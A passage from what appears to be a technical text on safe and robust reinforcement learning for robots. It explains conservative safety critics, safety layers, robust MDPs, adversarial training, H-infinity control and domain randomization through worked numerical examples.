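A critic is least reliable for actions that the robot has rarely tried. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make it err towards caution by adding a term to the error that the critic minimises:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

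Minimising this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the effect. Before each step, the program draws up to 100 actions and looks for one below the threshold

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat V$ is the observed rate in the last round of training. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the permitted rate is 3% and the last round had 1% failures, the threshold is 0.0002. If the last round had more than 3%, the threshold is negative. No probability can be below it, so the program falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk.

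Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure rate after each update. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}}\le\chi+\zeta+E-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the observed failure rate, $\Delta$ is the average overestimate in the critic's cost advantage, and $E$ is the same excess that made CPO's guarantee so weak. Overestimation can cancel $E$, but with $\gamma=0.99$ and a trust region of $\delta=0.01$, $E$ is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so $\Delta$ would have to be about $14\,\epsilon_C$. That is a very large overestimate unless the actions differ little in risk.

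In simulated tasks with a point robot, a car, a robot arm and a Laikago quadruped, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. The quadruped began with a policy that could already stand. Even with $\chi=0$, failures occurred because the critic was inaccurate early in training, but they fell below the set limit after about 500 episodes. Without earlier data, some failures are unavoidable because the critic learns only from signals that a failure has happened.

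The objective makes the critic overestimate risk only on average. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* notes that the critic can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

### Making the smallest correction

Dalal and colleagues avoid learning long-term risk. Their safety layer predicts only how the next command will change a measured quantity, such as position or temperature. If the quantity is now $\bar c(s)$ and must stay at or below $C$, the model is

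$$\bar c(s')\approx\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network learns the slopes $g(s)$, which give the effect of each part of the command. The layer then finds the command closest to the policy's proposal $\mu(s)$ that keeps the prediction within the limit. If at most one limit requires a correction, the answer is

$$a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top\mu(s)+\bar c(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

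Suppose a robot drives along a corridor. It is at 0.80 metres, must not pass 0.90, and updates its speed every 0.1 seconds. The learned slope is 0.1, so a command of 1 metre per second should move it 0.1 metres. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second, the predicted position is 0.95. The layer calculates

$$\lambda=\frac{0.1\times1.5+0.80-0.90}{0.1^2}=5,\qquad a^*=1.5-5\times0.1=1.0$$

The corrected command should bring the robot exactly to the limit of 0.90 metres. But if the floor is slippery and the robot slides, making the true slope 0.14, the same command takes it to 0.94 metres, 4 centimetres past the limit. A proposal of 0.9 metres per second would pass uncorrected because the predicted position is 0.89 metres, but the robot would end up at 0.926 metres.

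A safety margin can compensate for the error. If the layer used a limit of 0.87 metres, the corrected command would be 0.7 metres per second and the robot would stop at 0.898 metres. But to choose that margin, the engineer has to know how wrong the slope might be.

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. They fitted the slopes to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries. The layer prevented every violation in the evaluation episodes across ten runs per task, while penalties for approaching a boundary left many violations even at their best setting. The layer also sped up learning, because collisions no longer cut episodes short. Bharadhwaj and colleagues list the method as safe only after training, but Dalal and colleagues report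 that it never broke a constraint during training.

More accurate predictions did not always make the layer safer. When the data came from repeating one random action for a whole episode, the model's prediction error was lower than with a new random action at each step, but the layer worked less well. The data have to include the effects of changing the action.

Walking is harder than these tasks because a robot may approach a tilt limit and a joint limit together, and correcting for one can violate the other. A fall can also become unavoidable many time steps before the tilt passes its limit, so a one-step prediction cannot detect it in time. The layer has still been used elsewhere, for example with PPO in safe-control-gym, a set of simulated control tasks.

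### Filters built on a known model

A certified filter makes the same kind of correction with a model that has a known error bound. One common type uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. The filter looks for the smallest change to the command that satisfies

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$$

for a chosen $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If the robot starts safe and this condition holds at every step, $h$ can never become negative.

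In the corridor, $h$ can be the distance left before the limit, which is 10 centimetres. With $\eta=0.5$, the robot may cover up to half that distance in the next step. If the engineer knows only that the true slope is at most 0.14, the filter must use that value and limit the speed to 0.36 metres per second, so the robot moves at most 5 centimetres. The same reasoning applies at each later step. A known slope of 0.1 would have allowed 0.5 metres per second, so the uncertainty makes the robot slower. If the true slope were 0.30, outside the bound, the robot would move almost 11 centimetres at 0.36 metres per second and break the limit.

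### A model-based check with the wrong mass

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-based check on simulated robots whose mass differed from the model's. The policy chose each command and how long to hold it, since holding commands longer reduces communication. Before each command, the check, called run-time assurance (RTA), used a linear approximation of the dynamics to predict the robot's tilt at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt was too large, a conventional balancing controller took over and updated at the shortest interval.

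The proof covers only part of what the check is meant to do. It shows that, for the linear model at its nominal mass, each takeover brings the system no further from balance, as measured by a Lyapunov function, which combines all position and speed errors into one number. The tilt can still rise for a while, and the proof does not extend to the real, nonlinear dynamics. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, even the condition for the linear model failed at the chosen update rate.

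Haroon and colleagues then varied the mass by up to 30% in either direction but kept the check and the backup controller at their nominal settings. The learned policies with the check kept the pendulum, the cart with a pole and the quadrotors stable at every mass tested. A conventional method that also set its update times from the nominal model failed on the pendulum and the cart at 70% of nominal mass, because the lighter systems moved faster than it predicted.

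The check intervened on 13.91% of steps with the lighter cart, compared with 0.04% at the nominal mass, and the average interval between updates fell by 37%. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity to mass. With the three-dimensional quadrotor, the check never intervened at any mass, so that result is evidence for the policy's robustness but doesn't test the check.

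In the same study, policies trained with a Lagrangian penalty had violations on up to 35% of steps, while policies using the check had none. But the study counts violations with the check's own prediction, and the check overrides every command that fails it, so the checked policies could not have scored above zero. The stability results under changed mass are better evidence, though they cover only balancing tasks in simulation.

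### Safe exploration on the real system

Some recent methods learn a model of the dynamics while the robot operates and account for the model's uncertainty. They usually use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They permit only policies that are safe under every plausible version of the dynamics. As data accumulate, the range of plausible dynamics shrinks and the methods permit more policies.

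*ActSafe* (2024) first explores and then commits to a policy. Its proof bounds the uncertainty remaining along the path of any policy in the current safe set, and this bound shrinks as the robot completes more episodes. Vignola and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that pure exploration can sacrifice reward early on. They also say worst-case calculations over all plausible dynamics are usually intractable, and the approximations used in practice lose the original guarantee. Another 2026 method, by Wendl and colleagues, rewards the robot for gathering information. Its total loss of reward during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but Vignola and colleagues caution that methods of this type can be sensitive to tuning.

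In their own algorithm, the policy must stay within a tightened cost limit in every sampled model. It must also visit enough uncertain states to be informative. Once it does, the program maximises reward.

The method guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. This is still a limit on an average, the weakest of the three levels of safety, but it holds during learning. The proof assumes that the engineer can bound the difference between the true dynamics and the starting model by a number $B$, and knows at least one policy that is safe for all dynamics within that distance. If the starting model is a simulator, $B$ bounds the sim-to-real gap.

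The proof also needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the real robot. For a failure probability $\delta$ and a state with $n$ dimensions, the required number is

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where $\phi$ grows as the required match becomes closer. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\phi=1$, a robot with four state dimensions needs about 1,200 samples. One with 12 dimensions needs about 200 million, and a walking robot's state usually has more than that.

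Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. For high-dimensional tasks, they replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on hardware.

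## Training against the worst case: robust objectives and adversaries

Vignola and colleagues' method keeps the expected cost within budget under every sampled model of the robot. A robust objective similarly scores a policy by its worst return over an uncertainty set of possible dynamics.

The formal model is the robust Markov decision process (robust MDP). In the version that Grand-Clément (2026) sets out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the goal is

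$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi,P)$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the transition function $P$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set. The formula describes a game. The designer chooses a policy, and then an imaginary adversary picks the dynamics in the set that hurt that policy most.

This example uses the same two gaits, with a penalty of 50 per fall and an uncertainty set that contains only the dry and slippery floors.

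| Gait | Score on the dry floor | Score on the slippery floor | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 6.75 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The robust objective selects the slow gait, and would do so even if the robot met a slippery floor only once in a million episodes, because it ignores how likely each floor is. Averaging over floors would favor the slow gait only if more than about 24% of them were slippery. If 1% are slippery, the average scores are about 7.9 for the fast gait and 6.7 for the slow one, so choosing the slow gait lowers the average score by about 1.2.

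In exchange, the worst-case score gives the designer a lower bound on the policy's expected return under any dynamics in the set. If the designer builds the set from data by a procedure that captures the true dynamics 95% of the time, the bound holds for the real robot at least 95% of the time.

The bound covers only what the reward measures. Without the penalty for falling, the fast gait has the higher return on both floors, so it also scores higher on the robust objective despite its falls. A robust objective therefore needs a safety term in the reward or a separate limit on worst-case cost.

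### Choosing the worst case state by state

An engineer can check every combination of two gaits and two floors, but realistic sets contain infinitely many dynamics. Unless the set has further structure, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément proves this with the classic puzzle of deciding whether a round trip can visit every point of a network exactly once. The robot earns a reward only at its starting point, so the adversary chooses dynamics that keep it away for as long as possible, and computing the resulting worst-case return would solve the puzzle.

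Rectangularity removes this difficulty. In its most common form, sa-rectangularity, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

The worst case then splits into many small problems, and the best worst-case return $v(s)$ from each state satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

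To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for $v$, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this error at least halves every 69 rounds. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the error is not guaranteed to shrink this way for non-rectangular sets.

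*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) traces sa-rectangularity to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and a looser form, s-rectangularity, to a 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary treats each state separately but makes one joint choice for all the actions in that state, so the best policy may have to choose actions at random. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, these are the only two kinds of uncertainty set for which a Bellman equation of this type works.

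Real model errors are seldom independent across states. Suppose low floor friction makes a robot slip when it pushes off, high friction makes its toe catch when it swings the leg, and each problem lowers the return by 4 points. No single floor causes both, but a rectangular adversary can choose low friction for every push-off and high friction for every swing, lowering the return by 8 points. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that sa-rectangularity can make policies overly conservative for this reason. Another of the looser forms it lists, r-rectangularity, ties the transitions together through a small number of shared factors.

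Rectangular sets can also hide the value of finding out what the floor is like. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy without memory can guarantee a return of only 2.37, by choosing at random every time. A policy that remembers its first try can guarantee 4.29. If the adversary may also choose any odds in between, the worst case for the robot is that both doors give the reward half the time. Memory then doesn't help, and both policies guarantee 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that for every closed, convex rectangular set, memory cannot raise the worst-case return. A physical robot on a slippery floor, by contrast, can often notice the slipping within a few steps and slow down.

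### An adversary that pushes the robot

A walking robot has too many states for a program to update one by one. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced the set of possible dynamics with a second neural network that pushes the robot. They reasoned that model errors act like unexpected forces. Extra friction, for example, resembles a force on the foot against the direction of motion. Morimoto and Doya (2005) had already proposed training against a learned disturbance, and Pinto and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks.

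Their method, RARL, trains the two networks in turn:

1. Start the robot's policy and the adversary's policy with random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the robot while the adversary pushes it, and improve the robot's policy to raise the return.
3. Freeze the robot's policy. Run both again, and improve the adversary, whose reward at each step is the negative of the robot's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then discard the adversary.

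The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. In the original experiments, it pushed the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, the torso and feet of a running "half-cheetah", the centre of a swimmer, and a pole balanced on a cart. Its tactics were easy to interpret. The adversary pushed horizontally to slow the hopper while it was in the air, and pushed upwards when the foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

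Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, tested without an adversary.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy was 7 to 8% better than TRPO's on two tasks and about 1% worse on two others. RARL had the higher mean over all 50 policies on every task except the easy pole, so it made training more reliable even where it didn't improve the best result. When Pinto and colleagues changed the torso's mass or the friction after training, RARL's return fell less than TRPO's. The adversary had changed neither quantity during training, so this is evidence that training against pushes can also prepare a policy for other errors. But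 the experiments were entirely in simulation, measured return rather than falls or damage, and compared RARL only with a method trained under a single set of conditions.

When the limit on the adversary's force is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the limit shifts training towards worse outcomes, which Pinto and colleagues compare to lowering the fraction $\alpha$ in CVaR. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and the robot learns nothing from an adversary that can always knock it over. Newer variants, such as the one in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), still use the same zero-sum game.

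### Many adversaries, altered commands and false readings

A robot can learn to beat its adversary without becoming robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to lean north. It still leans when the wind stops, so it may fall over, and it is unprepared for wind from the south. Adding random noise to the adversary's choice helps little, because gusts that vary at every step cancel out, while a real wind keeps blowing from one side.

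Their method, RAP, trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\ \Big|\ \pi_\theta,\ \bar\pi_{\phi_i}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the robot's policy and $\bar\pi_{\phi_i}$ is adversary $i$. If the robot learns to lean north, an adversary that blows from the south can do more harm, so training pushes one of the adversaries to blow from there. The adversaries differ only because they start from different random parameters and learn from different episodes. A larger population can cover more kinds of disturbance, but each adversary gets less training. The robot maximises its average return against the population, so RAP is slightly less pessimistic than optimising purely for the worst case.

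RAP's adversaries alter the robot's commands instead of pushing its body. If the policy chooses command $a_t$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a_t$, the motors receive $a_t+\alpha\bar a_t$, where $\alpha$ limits the adversary's strength. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced this action-robust training in 2019, along with a version in which the adversary's command replaces the robot's with a fixed probability. Altered commands are a natural model of faulty motors but a poorer one of a heavier torso or a stickier joint, and Vinitsky and colleagues warn that adversaries of this type cannot reproduce many of those changes.

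Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on a simulated hopper, ant and half-cheetah. Policies trained against one adversary did badly against new ones, while RAP's policies continued to perform well. When mass and friction changed, training against a single adversary did not consistently help, but training against a population improved robustness on all three robots. A high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, so they chose their settings by testing on changed masses and frictions, then used eight further conditions for the final test.

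An adversary can also falsify what the robot senses. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), introduced by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2021, the adversary slightly shifts the robot's sensor readings but doesn't change its true state. For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the false reading. PPO can therefore train the adversary and the robot in turn, as in RARL. A policy with memory has an advantage because one false reading can make two states look alike.

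| Method | What the adversary may change | Closest real fault |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | Forces on chosen parts of the body | Shoves, contact errors |
| Action-robust training | The command on its way to the motors | Weak or inaccurate motors |
| RAP | The same command, with several adversaries | Steady errors that could go either way |
| ATLA | The sensor readings | Noise and drift in sensing |

Each adversary can change only what the table lists for its method. A robot that trained only with ATLA has never met a shove.

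### The link to H-infinity control

Control engineers worked on worst-case disturbances long before RARL, in a field called H-infinity ($H_\infty$) control. Its standard model is a linear system with state $x$, command $u$ and disturbance $w$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

The cost at each step is $x^\top Qx+u^\top R_u u-w^\top R_w w$. The controller chooses $u$ to minimise the total cost, and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w$ to maximise it. The last term penalises large disturbances, so a disturbance helps the adversary only if it increases the other two terms, summed over time, by more than its own penalty. At the equilibrium, both choices are linear in the state, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$. Because the disturbance may depend on the state, it can also represent the error from treating a nonlinear robot as linear.

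*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) places worst-case control at one end of a range. With only random noise, the best controller is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design for average performance. With only an adversary of limited power, the problem is $H_\infty$ control. With both noise and an adversary, the best controller falls between these two.

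The $H_\infty$ norm is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance over a whole run. For a system with one state variable, and with the weights from the cost included, it is

$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\frac{|C|\,\sqrt{Q+K^2R_u}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1-|A-BK|\big)}$$

If the norm is below 1, the controller is robustly stable, and the adversary's penalty for any disturbance exceeds the damage that disturbance does to a system that starts at rest. Ordinary stability is weaker and requires only $|A-BK|<1$, which means that the state shrinks when there is no disturbance.

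### When alternating training fails

The difference between the two kinds of stability can determine whether RARL works. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) applied RARL's alternating updates to a system with one state variable, where $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. They used exact gradients, so noisy data cannot explain the failure. The norms in the table follow from the formula above.

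| Controller gain $K$ | $A-BK$ | $H_\infty$ norm | Role in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | Start that is stable but not robustly stable |
| −5.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | Equilibrium that training should find |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | Start that is robustly stable |

Training that started from $K=-4.6$ failed at the adversary's first turn. The system amplifies some disturbances by a factor of more than 1, so the adversary can always improve its objective by making them larger. Its updates made the system unstable, even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

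Training from the robustly stable start, $K=-6.6$, failed one turn later. The adversary converged to $L=-2.56$, as it should, but the controller's updates against this fixed adversary also led to instability. The controller was exploiting the fact that the adversary could no longer respond. With the adversary's rule frozen at $w=2.56x$, the disturbance term subtracts about $13.6x^2$ from the controller's cost at every step, while the formula adds only $x^2$ for the state and $K^2x^2$ for effort. At a gain of −3, the formula subtracts more than it adds, so a larger state means a lower total cost. The total falls without limit as the gain approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

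Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule avoids both failures in linear systems. After every small update to the controller, the adversary trains until it finds its best response. A controller that starts robustly stable stays robustly stable and converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ updates. If the initial controller is only stable, an engineer can first adjust its gain to reduce the $H_\infty$ norm below 1. Adjusting an initial gain of −4.6 in this way was enough for even a simple schedule, with one update each for the controller and the adversary, to converge. The procedure requires measuring the norm, which is much harder for a legged robot that keeps making and breaking contact with the ground.

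Those proofs show that stable walking at the start of adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the training will stay stable. They leave open how often RARL fails on nonlinear robots, on which Pinto and colleagues trained hundreds of policies with some success. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, extends the convergence results to training from sampled runs without a known model, but again for linear systems.

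In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapt a stability condition from $H_\infty$ theory for nonlinear systems and impose it during training. They observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a steady controller. The adversary then improves faster than the controller, and the resulting policy can be less robust than one trained without an adversary.

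### The price of caution

A standing objection to robust training is that it sacrifices everyday performance to guard against conditions that may never occur. In the example of the two gaits, the robot walks slowly every day because of a floor it may never walk on. Adversaries make this problem worse because, according to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an adversary's best move in a zero-sum game is almost always a disturbance of maximum size.

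An engineer can shrink the uncertainty set. If it reaches only a fifth of the way from the dry floor to the slippery one, the worst scores are 6.9 for the fast gait and 6.7 for the slow gait, so the robot walks fast. But the smaller set does not protect the robot on floors outside it, and the fast gait still scores 2.5 on the fully slippery floor. How cautious the robot should be therefore depends on which floors it will meet, which the engineer can determine only by measuring.

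Other methods restrain the adversary. The 2019 vehicle paper gives it some reward for cooperating, so it uses weaker disturbances unless a strong one does enough harm. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats the robot as the leader in a game and the adversary as a follower whose goal blends two extreme scenarios. The engineer sets the blend to keep the task hard but solvable. The method outperformed its baselines, but on only two tasks. Reddi and colleagues (2024) start with an adversary that acts almost at random and make it more competent as the robot improves.

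For some uncertainty sets, no adversary is necessary, because the worst case has a formula. Suppose that at each step, with probability $\beta$, the adversary may move the robot to any state it likes. The worst-case value of an action is then

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-\gamma\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-\min_{s'}v(s')\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training target. The last is a regulariser, a penalty that grows with how much value the robot could lose. Adding it takes little extra computation if the lowest possible value is known.

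Even here, $\beta$ must be very small. At $\beta=0.001$, the adversary can knock the robot over in 39% of 500-step episodes, whichever gait it uses. Starting from the dry floor, the worst-case fall rates are then 42% for the fast gait and 40% for the slow one. With a penalty of 50, and assuming a fall doesn't reduce the other rewards, the fast gait scores −10.9 and the slow one −12.8, so the fast gait is now the robust choice. A set that is too large can make a robot less careful, because careful walking no longer prevents many falls.

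A similar shortcut exists for sensor errors. In 2020, before ATLA, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a penalty on how much the chosen action changes when the sensor reading changes slightly. They proved that the return lost to false readings is at most proportional to the largest such change. A smooth policy is therefore robust to small sensor errors, but the proof doesn't cover physical differences such as a wrong mass or a wet floor.

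### Adding robustness after training

All these methods fix the level of caution before or during training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add caution after training, without retraining any network. Their method requires a policy from model-based reinforcement learning, which also trains one network to predict the next state and another to estimate the value $V$ of each state.

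Before each command, a planner starts from the trained policy's suggestion and simulates many possible sequences of commands with the predictive network. After every predicted step, it shifts the predicted state in the direction that lowers the estimated value fastest:

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{Proj}\left(\delta-\eta\,\frac{\nabla V(s'+\delta)}{\|\nabla V(s'+\delta)\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the shift, $\eta$ is a step size, and Proj shortens the shift if it exceeds a set radius. One to three repetitions were enough. The planner favours the commands that score best under these pessimistic predictions, and the robot carries out the first one. An engineer can change the radius at any time to make the same policy more or less cautious in different buildings.

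The shifts can lead to states where the predictive network is unreliable, so Herremans and colleagues use an ensemble of networks and stop each simulation when their predictions differ too much. In a test with a simulated robot arm called Reacher, the method without this safeguard did worse than the original policy.

The tests covered five trained policies per task, each run for 20 episodes per condition, on the Reacher arm and the hopper. The robust planner lost less return than the original policy when the hopper's torso mass and friction, or the arm's damping and gear ratio, changed. Planning without the pessimistic shifts often brought no benefit, although it helped considerably with the arm. For the hopper, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, and performance declined at 0.12. Longer simulations improved robustness until prediction errors built up beyond about 70 steps.

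The planner is slow for a walking robot. Computing each hopper command took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on four types of graphics processor, while sending 50 commands a second leaves only 0.02 seconds for each. Those timings used 20-step simulations, but the listed hopper settings use 40 steps. Reacher needs only five steps, and its commands took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds.

The method also has no worst-case guarantee. Its shifts minimise the original policy's expected value under nominal conditions, and the states with the lowest nominal value may not be the most dangerous ones when the dynamics are wrong. Herremans and colleagues argue that they often are, since a hopper that is about to fall is in danger under any model. They compared their planner only with the original policy and with planning without the shifts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding robustness after training works as well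 as training for it.

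## Training over many simulators: domain randomization

Worst-case training prepares a robot for the most harmful dynamics in a set. Domain randomization instead trains it in many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters and maximises its average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the parameters of one simulator, such as its friction and masses, $P_\xi$ is the resulting transition function, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the training program draws $\xi$. According to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the method is so simple that it has become the default tool for moving policies from simulators to robots.

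The designer's choice of $\mu$ can decide which policy wins. With a penalty of 50 per fall, the two gaits have these average scores:

| Training episodes on the slippery floor | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.45 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 6.63 |

At 10%, training produces the fast gait, even though the robot falls in 15% of episodes on the slippery floor when using it. At 50%, training produces the slow gait, with the same robot and floors. Worst-case training would produce the slow gait in both cases.

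### A training run

Randomization needs no new learning algorithm. One training cycle runs as follows:

1. Draw a set of parameters $\xi$ from $\mu$ for each simulated robot.
2. Run the current policy in each simulator without giving it the parameters.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using all the episodes together.
4. Draw new parameters and repeat.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to teach a Fetch robot arm to push a puck to a target. It varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint and the height of the table. Most stayed fixed throughout each episode of about four seconds, but sensor noise and the time between commands changed at every step because they also fluctuate on a real robot.

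The distribution used to draw values matters as well as the range. Peng and colleagues let each segment's mass vary from a quarter of its default to four times that default. Uniform draws from this range would make the segment heavier than its default 80% of the time. They drew masses on a logarithmic scale instead, so half the draws fall below the default and half above.

Randomization ranges differ widely between projects. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block, and centred many of its ranges on measurements of the hand. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a Unitree A1 quadruped, and *CTBC* (2025) covers a two-legged wheeled robot that climbs obstacles without cameras. Ranges marked × are multiples of the simulator's default value.

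| Parameter | Peng and colleagues (arm) | Andrychowicz and colleagues (hand) | Kumar and colleagues (quadruped) | *CTBC* (wheeled biped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.7 to 1.3 × | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Mass | 0.25 to 4 × (arm segments) | 0.5 to 1.5 × | 0 to 6 kg payload | −0.5 to 2 kg payload |
| Motors | 0.5 to 2 × (gains) | 0.75 to 1.5 × (gains) | 0.9 to 1.1 × (strength) | 0.8 to 1.2 × (torque) |
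| Delay | 1 to 8 ms on average, added to a 40 ms step | Random delays to commands | Not varied | 0 to 20 ms |

### Results with and without randomization

The arm and hand studies both trained policies with some or all of the randomization removed, then tested them on the physical robot. The arm had to bring the puck within 7 centimetres of the target. The hand kept turning the block to new orientations until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one turn, or completed 50 turns.

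| Training | Arm: success rate | Hand: median successful turns |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 89% | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 8.5 |
| Fixed time between commands | 29% | not tested |
| No delays, motor backlash or other added effects | not tested | 2 |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% | not tested |
| No randomized physics | not tested | 2 |
| No randomization | 0% | 0 |

The policies had memory, except for the arm policy trained without randomization. It is fairer to compare that policy with an arm policy trained with randomization but no memory, which succeeded in 67% of trials. Each figure comes from only 10 to 28 trials, but the difference between some randomization and none is far too large to be due to chance.

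Simulated sensor noise mattered less for the hand because its motion-capture system was very accurate. When cameras and a neural network estimated the block's position instead, training without the noise lowered the median from 11.5 turns to 3.5.

Randomization made training much slower. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to teach the task in a single simulator and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomization. On their computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. A large gap also remained between simulation and the real hand, where the policy managed a median of 13 turns, compared with 50, the maximum, in simulation.

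### Memory lets a policy adapt

A policy that receives only the current state must act the same way in every simulator where that state could occur. A policy with memory can use its past commands and their results to estimate which simulator it is in, and adjust. If the robot could identify the floor immediately, it would use the fast gait on dry floors and the slow one on slippery floors. Its average score would be 7.85 with 10% slippery floors and 7.25 with 50%, better than either gait alone. A real policy would lose part of this advantage during the steps it needs to identify the floor.

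Policies with memory usually use a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. On the real hand, the policy with such a network made a median of 13 turns, while one without memory made 3.5 and often got stuck. In a simulator without randomization, both kinds of policy learned equally well, so memory probably helped because conditions varied. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the numbers in its memory were enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

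The arm results are less clear. The recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 70% of 20 trials for a policy that received its last eight states and commands as extra inputs. That difference could be chance. The recurrent policy also succeeded in 91% of trials when the team changed how the puck slid by taping a packet of crisps under it.

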